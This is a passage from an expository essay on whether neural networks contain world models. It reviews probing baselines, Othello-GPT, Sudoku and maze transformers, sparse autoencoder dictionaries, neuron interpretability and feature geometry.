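Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, set a much stricter standard. Their world models preserve the structure of real processes and capture, in an abstract and efficient form, how those processes work, as a physics engine does for moving objects. In a later wording, quoted in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, they add that the representations must be "behaviorally efficacious", meaning that they affect what the system does. The sentiment neuron doesn't meet this standard because it doesn't represent how anything works.

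Yildirim and Paul contrast knowledge that draws on such a model with instrumental knowledge, the ability to answer well across many tasks by whatever means. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it chose the ball on the box every time. When they replaced the words with "sphere" and "cube", it gave the opposite answer eight times out of ten. A simulation of the forces would have given the same answer to both questions. Two questions put to one model from 2023 are weak evidence about language models in general, but the design is good because it changes the words without changing the physics.

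Yildirim and Paul also treat world models as a matter of degree. A coarse simulation can show whether a liquid will run left or right, but predicting its exact path needs a finer one, and a network may acquire only as much detail as its training rewards. Anyone who claims that a network has a world model should therefore state how closely they think it matches the world. Yildirim and Paul discuss a study by Abdou and colleagues that compared distances between colours in human perception with distances between the same colours in a language model. The match was statistically significant, which is enough to reject the hypothesis that the two are unrelated. But the correlation was only about 0.2, far too low to support the claim that the model has a map of colour.

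Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three tiers. *Conceptual understanding* needs a feature that brings together many descriptions of one thing, such as the feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. *State-of-the-world understanding* needs links between features, which may be fixed, like the link between Michael Jordan and basketball, or may change with events, as the board does in Othello. *Principled understanding* needs a compact mechanism that produces many facts from one rule. Their example is a network trained on addition modulo 113, which learned to treat numbers as rotations. To add 55 and 71, it turns through 126 steps, passes the starting point and ends at 13.

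These tiers fit the motley mix well because they classify the mechanism behind a particular task rather than the whole network. They are less useful as a scale for world models, because the addition network reaches the top tier with no changing situation to track, and the middle tier combines criteria that need separate evidence. Beckmann and Queloz's own analysis of Othello illustrates the second problem. They found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie near one another, in an arrangement like the board's grid, but they caution that nobody has shown how the network uses that arrangement.

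### How much to demand

A minimal definition is useful because people can test it now. It covers much of what researchers already call a world model, and it gives engineers something to edit. It also directs attention to how a system works. Li and colleagues point out that a table of move sequences could predict every position in noughts and crosses, but that it wouldn't be helpful to call the table a model of the game.

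But how much behaviour can prove depends on the range of tasks, because some tasks are too varied for a table. Nayebi (2026) proves that an agent must have a predictive, structured internal state if it does well on average across certain families of tasks that involve predicting what will follow from an action. In the four rooms, a system can be right on walks of every length only if it has some way of telling the rooms apart.

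The argument for a demanding definition is that people expect a system with a world model to cope when things change. Quanta Magazine makes this argument, citing a model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets. A minimal world model gives no reason to expect a system to cope with such changes, since the pattern system has one too. The drawback of a demanding definition is that if it required everything from structure to re-use, a network that tracked a board perfectly but did nothing else with that information would count as having no world model, and researchers would have no term for what it did have.

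The minimal definition of a world model is too weak to distinguish one from a feature inventory, because a single feature can satisfy it. The term can stay loose as long as the criteria for each claim are explicit. The table below orders claims roughly from weakest to strongest. Planning comes last because it also requires the network to compare outcomes, and it may be hard to detect from outside the network. *General agents need world models* (2025) notes that agents built without an explicit world model may still learn an implicit one, and perhaps an implicit way to plan with it.

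The scores are based on how the two systems are built. An experimenter with only a probe could not have assigned most of them, and would have found that in this domain the room can be decoded just as well from the raw moves.

| Claim | Criteria asserted | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it | Pattern system | Position system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The property can be read | None | A simple probe reads it correctly on new inputs | The probe does no better than guessing | On short walks | Yes |
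| The state affects the output | Part of use | Editing the state changes the output to suit the new value | The edit has no effect, or only causes unrelated errors | Yes | Yes |
| The states are related as things in the domain are | Structure | Relations named in advance hold among the states | A shuffled pairing of states and things fits equally well | No | Yes |
| The states change as the domain does | Structure, dynamics | The states stay correct through long, unfamiliar sequences | The states drift from the true situation as sequences grow | No | Yes |
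| The model uses the relations | Structure, use | Editing one relation changes the outputs that depend on it, and success depends on the match with the domain | Outputs stay the same when the relation changes | No | Yes |
| The states can stand for absent or new situations | Decoupling, recombination | The states give correct results for imagined events and new combinations | They work only with current input or familiar combinations | No | Yes, for new routes |
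| The same states serve other tasks | Re-use | Editing the states changes performance on several tasks in matching ways | Each task depends on its own stored answers | No | Only with an added search |
| The model plans with it | Dynamics, use, decoupling | States for possible outcomes precede the choice, and editing a predicted outcome changes the choice | The choice stays the same whatever outcome the states predict | No | No |

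## Probing for structure and setting the baseline

A probe that names the walker's room correctly nine times out of ten seems to show that a network keeps track of the room. Whether it does depends on how well a probe could do without any such tracking, and for the four rooms we can work that out. Suppose the walks are long and the walker picks at random between the two open doors. Blind guessing is right 25% of the time. A probe with access to only the last three moves would do much better, because the latest east-or-west move gives the column and the latest north-or-south move gives the row. Three times out of four, the last three moves include both kinds. Otherwise one coordinate is a coin toss, so the expected accuracy is

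$$\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 87.5\%.$$

The pattern system's detectors contain exactly this record, so a score of 90% is hardly evidence against it.

### From a score to a share of the gap

After choosing a property, a researcher might train a linear probe, which multiplies the activations from one layer by a matrix of weights to get a score for each possible value. Training adjusts the weights until the true value tends to score highest. For a quantity such as latitude, the probe is a regression. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs that weren't used to train it.

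Testing a probe on a random split of the data shows only that it works on new examples of familiar kinds, and a set of feature detectors could produce the same result. To test for relations, the researcher has to hold out a whole group whose answers follow from its relation to the rest, such as every city in one country.

The score then needs two others beside it. The floor is what a probe could reach without the structure in question, and the ceiling is the best that anyone could do with the full input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reports the share of the gap between them that the probe recovers:

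$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

In the four rooms, the moves determine the room, so the ceiling is 100%, and a score of 90% recovers a fifth of the gap between floor and ceiling. A negative share means the probe scored below the floor.

A floor depends on how the input is described. Adding the length of the walk to the last three moves raises the floor in the four rooms to 100%. Every move changes either the column or the row, so after an even number of moves the walker must be in A or C, which resolves any ambiguity left by the last three moves. No probe could then score above the floor, so no score could show that the network tracks the room. Garg therefore recommends fixing the description before looking at any scores, and reporting floors for several increasingly rich descriptions when no single one is the obvious choice.

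The gap can also nearly vanish in real data. Earlier probes had predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg found that a classifier using only the wording of the same conversations reached 92% to 98%. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written the conversations while playing users with those attributes, so the wording made those attributes easy to identify. Llama-2-Chat may well have a model of its user, but the probes' accuracy on these conversations can't establish that it does.

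### Memorising probes and untrained networks

A probe may also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this in probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the probe's scores on the real task and the control task *selectivity*.

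A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, so almost all of its success could have come from memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second was more selective, which suggests that the first layer mainly made it easier to identify individual words.

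Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that such a control is too unlike language. The word *love* can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe is a pure memoriser. This is a reason not to treat the control score as a floor, but it is a weaker objection to using the control to measure how much a probe can memorise, which is a property of the probe.

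Researchers can also design a control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes that predict whether transplanting a state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using only the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes outperform the second control.

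An untrained network provides a different baseline. Its weights are random, but its activations still contain information about the input in scrambled form, and a probe can often recover some of it. If a probe does nearly as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, its accuracy is little evidence about what training produced.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had sixty tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc, and nothing in the input showed which squares were neighbours.

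On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a copy trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the error rate of about 27% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, against about 25% for the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

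Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been looking for the wrong property. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, whatever its colour. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc of the player to move and $-1$ for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. If black counts as $+1$ and white as $-1$, then

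$$\text{colour} = m \times t.$$

A linear probe can add multiples of $m$ and $t$ but can't multiply the two together, and because the turns alternate, $m$ alone gives the wrong colour about half the time. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy when the labels were changed to mine, theirs and empty, compared with 75.0% for black, white and empty. The earlier probes with a hidden layer presumably did the multiplication themselves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes the same pattern in language models trained on chess.

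Both groups also edited the network's internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues picked one square and adjusted the activations, layer by layer, until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal prediction as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network was not just recalling positions from training.

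Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector to the residual stream at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. These directions also seem to be the network's only linear representation of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the directions from the activations and retrained the probe. Its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is no better than chance.

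### What a floor does to the Othello scores

Part of the board is easy to predict, because a square is empty until someone plays on it and a disc often still has its original colour. Garg measured how accurately baselines could predict the board from such facts. The simplest used only the position of the square and the move number, and reached 62%. The most detailed also used who had placed each disc and how long ago, but did not calculate which discs had been flipped. It reached 80% when the labels were black, white and empty, and 81% when they were mine, theirs and empty. Always choosing the most common label gives 46%.

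| What the probe reads | Probe | Accuracy | Share of gap above the simplest floor | Share of gap above the placement floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.745 | 33% | −30% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.892 | 72% | 45% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.986 | 96% | 92% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Nonlinear | 0.985 | 96% | 92% |

All four probes beat guessing, but the linear black-and-white probe does worse than a record of who placed each disc where, so its score is no evidence that the network works out flips. When Garg gave a linear probe both that record and the activations, the activations added nothing for black and white but added 18 percentage points for mine and theirs. The placement record lacks only the flips, so the last column measures how much of their effect each probe recovers. A baseline that estimated flips by rough rules would score higher,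 and the shares in that column would shrink.

The 45% probably reflects Garg's small training set rather than a weakness in the network's representation of the board. Garg trained each probe on about 4,700 positions, far fewer than in the original experiment, where the nonlinear probe reached 98.3%. Measured against the same floor, that would be roughly nine-tenths of the gap. The small training set doesn't explain the linear probe's result, because the original linear probe, at 79.6%, was also no better than the floor.

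### Sixty-four readers or one board

Even a perfect probe score would not show whether the network represents the board as a whole or has sixty-four separate detectors. The board probe consists of sixty-four probes, one for each square, and nothing in their training requires the directions for different squares to be related. The edits show that later layers respond correctly to each square, but a large collection of local heuristics could also produce those responses.

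Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for parts that the readers share. Their probe multiplies the activations by a matrix to get a small table $B$. It also learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each of the three possible contents, and it scores every pairing as

$$\text{score}(s, c) = r_s^{\top} B f_c.$$

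All the squares use the same vectors for mine, theirs and empty. With only 52 numbers in each square's vector, the probe reached 99% accuracy. It used 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. In a three-dimensional plot, the square vectors formed a curved sheet that showed the board's rows and columns. Edits made through this probe changed the predicted moves almost without error, even when several squares changed at once.

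This is better evidence of structure than sixty-four good scores, but the saving in weights makes it look stronger than it is. Only the differences among a square's three scores matter, so separate probes need just two directions per square, or 65,536 weights, and the saving is about 14%. And if each square's vector had 64 numbers, the shared probe could reproduce any sixty-four unrelated probes exactly, so only its success with shorter vectors is evidence of structure. The curved sheet should also be compared with a baseline, because Li and colleagues had found a jumbled version of the board's grid even in probes trained on an untrained network. They suggested that such shapes might reflect correlations between neighbouring squares.

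A correct prediction about a case left out of the probe's training data would be stronger evidence. A researcher could learn the shared parts of the probe from sixty-three squares, then learn the last square's vector only from positions where that square is empty or holds one of the mover's own discs. The shared vector for *theirs* should then be enough to identify the opponent's discs on that square, which there would be no reason to expect if the readers for different squares were unrelated.

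### A Sudoku network without cells

Probes for mine and theirs, like probes for black and white, treat the square as the unit. That was the wrong unit for the network in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026), a transformer trained on 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, each written as a list of clues followed by a solver's steps. It completed 97.5% of new grids correctly. Linear probes for the digit in each cell never exceeded 80%, but probes for whether a digit was present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers.

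The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because a baseline that only tallies the clues would also be perfect. Each clue names a cell and a digit, so the tally gives the digits in every row. The failure of the cell probes is more informative. A tally would have made those probes perfect as well, so whatever the network stores in linear form isn't a tally.

Further evidence came from probes for whether a digit could legally go in a particular cell, which were also perfect in the middle layers. A digit can go there only if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box. If the network has a separate direction for each of these groups, the direction for a cell should be the sum of its three groups' directions. We can test this using the cosine between two cells' directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine should be about 1/3 for cells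 that share one group, 2/3 for cells that share two, and 0 for cells that share none. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured averages of 0.33, 0.65 and close to 0, respectively.

Relations between directions need a baseline just as scores do, and here the baseline is surprisingly high. Each Sudoku cell has twenty others that could rule out a digit. Two cells in the same row but different boxes share seven of those twenty, and two cells in the same row and box share thirteen. Directions that merely added up the relevant clues would therefore have cosines of 0.35 and 0.65, almost exactly what the researchers found. Adding up clues and representing rows, columns and boxes predict different cosines only for cells with no group in common, where adding up clues predicts 0.1 to 0.3. The directions for those cells are nearly at right angles, which, together with the failed cell probes, favours rows, columns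 and boxes.

The network also uses these directions. When Kniazev and Fijalkow overwrote them to indicate that a digit was already present in a cell's row, column and box, the top prediction changed in 99% of cases. A researcher who ran only the cell probes would have concluded that the network represented the grid imprecisely.

### Colours, places and dates

Researchers had looked for maps in language models trained on ordinary text before such baselines were common. The colour study by Abdou and colleagues (2021) tested relations directly but found only a weak match. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, got much higher scores with linear probes. They gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, and trained probes to predict coordinates and years of death from the activations. For the largest model, $R^2$ (the share of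 the variation that the predictions account for) was 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death.

Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a feature inventory could produce such a map. If the model had only one feature per country, a probe could learn each country's latitude and longitude from its training labels and place every city at its country's centre. The geography would then be in the probe rather than the model. To test this, they kept whole countries out of the probe's training. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, holding out countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this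 weak evidence for a real map, since a hierarchy of features for larger regions could have the same effect.

The other worry is that word co-occurrence already encodes location, because places near each other appear with many of the same words. *World Properties without World Models* tests this on Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, using static word vectors as the baseline. Averaging the vectors for the words in a name gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, compared with 0.87 for the smallest Llama-2 model. Garg got 0.61 from the spelling of the names alone. For places within New York City, spelling gave 0.33 and the largest Llama-2 model gave 0.36, a difference within the margin of error.

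A high $R^2$ is also weaker evidence of a map than it seems. Predicting each place's coordinates from its country alone would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the models. A map should also capture how places are arranged within a country, and there the smallest Llama-2 model's predictions correlated with the truth at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, though this is still well above the 0.06 and 0.05 from one set of static vectors. When a whole continent was left out of the probes' training data, every representation predicted the locations of its places less accurately than a guess at the average position.

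A stricter baseline uses one static vector per Wikipedia article, which removes the ambiguity of names like Paris. On places that have such vectors, the baseline scores 0.79. The smallest Llama-2 model scores 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude, which closes about half of the gap to a perfect score. For years of death, the baseline scores 0.80 and the model 0.82, a difference too small to count as evidence. The model's median error for places is about 760 km, compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors. But this baseline may be too high, because each article vector already identifies its place, while a language model has to infer it from the name.

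None of this shows that the models lack maps. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a theory of why the geometry appears. If how often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, simple word-embedding models will arrange the names on a curved sheet, and dates along a curve. The researchers proved this for those models and found similar shapes in large language models. On this account, a language model could have learned its map from word co-occurrence. Static word vectors have the same geometry but no later processing that could use it, so we need evidence that a language model uses its map to show that it does more than store it.

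## What a dictionary of features can show

A probe finds only the properties that a researcher thinks to look for, such as the digits in the cells of a Sudoku grid. A feature dictionary doesn't require the researcher to choose properties in advance, but even a complete list of features can leave out how they relate to each other.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

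$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per entry, $b$ sets a threshold for each, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries stay off. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the entries' directions, each of length 1, in proportion to their strengths:

$$\hat{x} = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_n d_n + c.$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$, the constant $c$ and the directions to reduce the loss

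$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n).$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second, the sparsity penalty, discourages switching on many entries, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the few strongest entries.

To label an entry, a researcher collects the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model describes what those passages have in common. A good label should also let someone predict where the entry will be active in new text.

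Spies, Edwards and colleagues trained autoencoders on the 512-dimensional residual streams of small transformers (*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, 2024). Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of 2,048 features, and in one dictionary about 21 were active at a time. The transformers behaved the same when the researchers replaced the original activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, so the dictionaries had captured the information that later layers used.

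### A perfect list of rooms

Suppose an autoencoder trained on the position system finds four entries, "in room A", "in room B", "in room C" and "in room D". Each is active only in its own room, and together they reconstruct the activations exactly. No dictionary could do better, but this one doesn't show which rooms are connected by doors. Four rooms make six pairs, each with or without a door, so there are 64 possible floor plans. In 38 of them a walker can reach every room, and a system that tracked the walker through any of those 38 could have the same four entries.

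The dictionary also doesn't show how a move changes the position. The autoencoder's loss is computed on each activation vector separately, so shuffling the steps of every walk would not change the resulting dictionary. The position system gets from A to B by looking up "east" in its table, but that table is stored in its fixed weights, and the autoencoder is trained only on activations.

Recording which entries follow which as the walker moves would recover the doors from the pattern system too. On short walks, whenever the walker goes east from A, a detector for walks ending in A is active first, then one for walks ending in B. The detectors follow this order because the walker can't go through walls.

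### Entries that depend on the dictionary

The entries may also differ from the parts that the network uses. Suppose the position system's activations encode both the room and the latest move, with each vector the sum of a room direction and a move direction. All these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A walker can enter each of the four rooms by two moves, which makes eight combinations. A dictionary could have separate entries for the four rooms and the four moves, or it could have eight compound entries, such as "in B after going east".

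A dictionary with separate entries and one with compound entries can both rebuild every vector exactly, using eight entries each. The penalty is $2\lambda$ with separate entries, because two are active at strength 1, and about $1.41\lambda$ with compound entries, because one is active at strength $\sqrt{2}$. Training therefore favours the compounds, and a researcher reading the list would find no entry for the current room.

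The same arithmetic explains feature absorption, a fault that Chanin and colleagues named in *A is for Absorption* (2024). An entry that seemed to mark words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short", because a separate entry for "short" had absorbed the information about its first letter. In the four rooms, an entry for "west is open" might not activate in B because the entry for B already includes that information. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the system had no record of B's western door.

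Entries also change with the size of the dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues reported that a single entry for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three in a larger dictionary. Such a split may add detail rather than indicate a mistake. However, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues found no size at which the list was both complete and made of the smallest parts. Larger dictionaries contained features that smaller ones had missed, but a second autoencoder could still break up their entries. It divided one for Einstein, for example, into parts for scientists, Germany and fame.

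The entries in a dictionary also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders from different random starting points on the same activations. For Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the entries matched across dictionaries with 131,072 entries each.

Feature labels, like probes, need to be compared against a baseline from an untrained network. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that the labels scored about as highly on automated tests as those for trained transformers. A dictionary entry can get a good label because it responds reliably to one word, even if the network has learned nothing.

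An autoencoder writes activations as a sum of features, but later layers need not respond to each feature separately. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but together steered towards an unrelated one. Optimised vectors may produce activations that ordinary text never produces, so these results cast more doubt on edits to activations than on dictionary features learned from ordinary text.

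Few researchers now expect a dictionary to provide a final list of a model's parts. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down completely into interpretable parts. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team's priorities had shifted substantially, partly because of the needs of present-day safety work.

### Back to the neurons

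Some researchers have returned to studying neurons, which are already part of the network. Each transformer layer contains a block of neurons after its attention step. A neuron computes one number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. Researchers had turned away from neurons because many each seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one image model. The leading explanation for these mixed responses was superposition.

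Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread those cases. When positive and negative activations are counted separately, preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations.

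More systematic measurements support the same conclusion. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations among one model's expert neurons, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as the entries of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name John, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and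 Dunlap sampled.

Being able to read individual neurons does not make a whole prediction readable, because a prediction can depend on many thousands of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, which grows from about 14,000 to about 286,000 in the Gemma 3 family. Dictionaries may still be needed elsewhere in the network, since Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream even if the neurons are free of it.

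Settling the debate about neurons would not settle whether a model has a world model. Each of the pattern system's detectors has one job, and only one is active at a time, but they do not form a map. We could spread the position system's variable over a hundred neurons, none with an obvious label, and its table would still give the right room after every move.

Clean units are still useful, because it is easier to look for relations among parts that one can name.

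### Shapes among the features

One way to look for relations is to check whether entries follow the layout of the domain. In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero gave a language model about 20,000 placenames from Britain, Italy and four American states. They used a statistic that measures whether nearby places get similar values, and report that features for the names show spatial patterns. But they gave each name together with its country, province or state, so a feature that responded only to the name of a province would also show a spatial pattern.

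The directions of a dictionary's entries can contain information that their labels do not. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for each day of the week. If the seven directions are at right angles, every pair of days is $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the arrangement does not show that Tuesday is next to Monday. If the days are instead evenly spaced in order around a circle of radius 1, the distance between neighbouring days is 0.87, rising to 1.56 for days two steps apart and 1.95 for days three steps apart. Moving forward a day is then the same rotation from any starting day.

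In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary entries with similar directions and plotted the activations reconstructed from each group. The groups for days and months formed rings, and splitting these into independent one-dimensional features would lose the order. Language statistics can produce rings just as they can produce maps, so evidence for a world model must also show that the language model uses the ring.

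Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the geometry of Llama 3.1 8B's activations with that of its output probabilities. They asked the model questions such as which day is four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve to the probabilities the model gave to each day. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when they measured distances between activations in a straight line. For months, the correlations were 0.89 along the curves and 0.53 in a straight line.

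They then replaced the model's activations with points along a path from one day to another. When the path followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. When it cut straight across the circle, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model's prediction of a bell curve over numbers. Moving the activations in a straight line to shift the bell curve's centre made it much wider, while moving them along the curved set of activations kept its shape.

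The ordered answers are less surprising than they look, because Wurgaft and colleagues drew their curve through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. The reverse test is more convincing. They started from a path through the output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the fitted curve accounted for 77% of the variation in those activations, compared with 42% for a straight line. But they used the 28th of the model's 32 layers, where the model has probably worked out most of the answer. The experiment shows that the last few layers respond to the ring, but not that the model counts days by going round it.

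In a second task, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the cells of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long random walk through them. The words' activations came to form a curved sheet with the grid's layout. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed which row the model acted as if it were in, but not which column. Ordinary text could not have taught the model this arrangement, so it must have learned it from the walk. That makes this task much closer to the four rooms than a list of weekdays is.

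### Features for doors

Some dictionary entries stand for relations. Spies and colleagues studied two transformers that solve mazes on grids of up to seven by seven cells. The input lists the openings between neighbouring cells in random order, with a semicolon after each, and then gives the start and the target. After the first layer, dictionary entries at each semicolon stood for the opening just listed. One network, Terry, had a single entry for each opening. The other, Stan, combined an entry for the opening with a general one for semicolons.

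Together these entries describe a floor plan, which the four entries like "in room A" do not. The floor-plan entries are weak evidence that the model learned a map, because the input lists every opening and each entry might just be a copy of one item from that list.

The attention heads that write the entries show how the network puts them together. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, the two cells an opening connects always have different colours. In Stan, one head mainly handles cells of one colour and two others mainly handle cells of the other. Spies and colleagues computed what these heads would write for each opening and found that it closely matched the dictionary's direction for that opening, once they allowed for the semicolon entry. So an opening's direction combines parts for its two cells, and openings that meet at a cell should share a part, even though the dictionary listed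 them as separate items.

The researchers then switched entries on and off and checked whether the network's route fit the altered maze. Adding an opening worked better than removing one. In Stan, additions worked 35% of the time, and every removal test failed because Stan could not solve mazes with more openings than it had seen in training. Yet Stan could sometimes use an extra opening that the researchers added to its activations.

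A successful addition is good evidence, because the network has to combine the new opening with the existing ones to find a route. The difficulty of removing openings suggests that the networks may have another record of each opening besides the dictionary entry. The two edits were also unequal, because the researchers added an opening by setting its entry to its maximum at every semicolon, while a real opening appears at only one semicolon.

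### Who did what to whom

The maze networks combine two cells into one opening, and the order of the cells makes no difference. Word order matters in a sentence, but adding up features for *cats*, *chase* and *dogs* gives the same vector whether the cats chase the dogs or the dogs chase the cats. A dictionary could have separate entries for cats as subject and cats as object, but 80 nouns in two positions would then need 160 entries, and nothing would link the two entries for cats.

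McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test a different arrangement, in which a network has one vector $f$ for each word and one vector $r$ for each position, or role, and multiplies them:

$$x \approx W\left(f_{\text{cats}} \otimes r_{\text{subject}} + f_{\text{chase}} \otimes r_{\text{verb}} + f_{\text{dogs}} \otimes r_{\text{object}}\right) + b.$$

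The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and $W$ turns the resulting table back into a vector. Eighty nouns and two positions now need only 82 vectors.

McCoy and colleagues' method, DISCOVER, starts with a researcher's guess about the roles. It fits the vectors so that the formula matches the network's activations as closely as possible, then replaces those activations with the formula's output and checks whether the network still answers correctly. They applied it to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, replacing the activations for the varying part of the input at every layer. With roles suited to each task, accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points. A formula that gave every word the same role did worse.

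A researcher can also use the formula to edit a relation. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracting *polite* as an adjective of the object and adding it back as an adjective of the subject made GPT-OSS act as if the economists were polite in 98% of cases. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit, including changes of word, was 90.3%. Moving a word to a new role usually required changing the activations of other words too, so the model does not store the structure of a sentence in one place.

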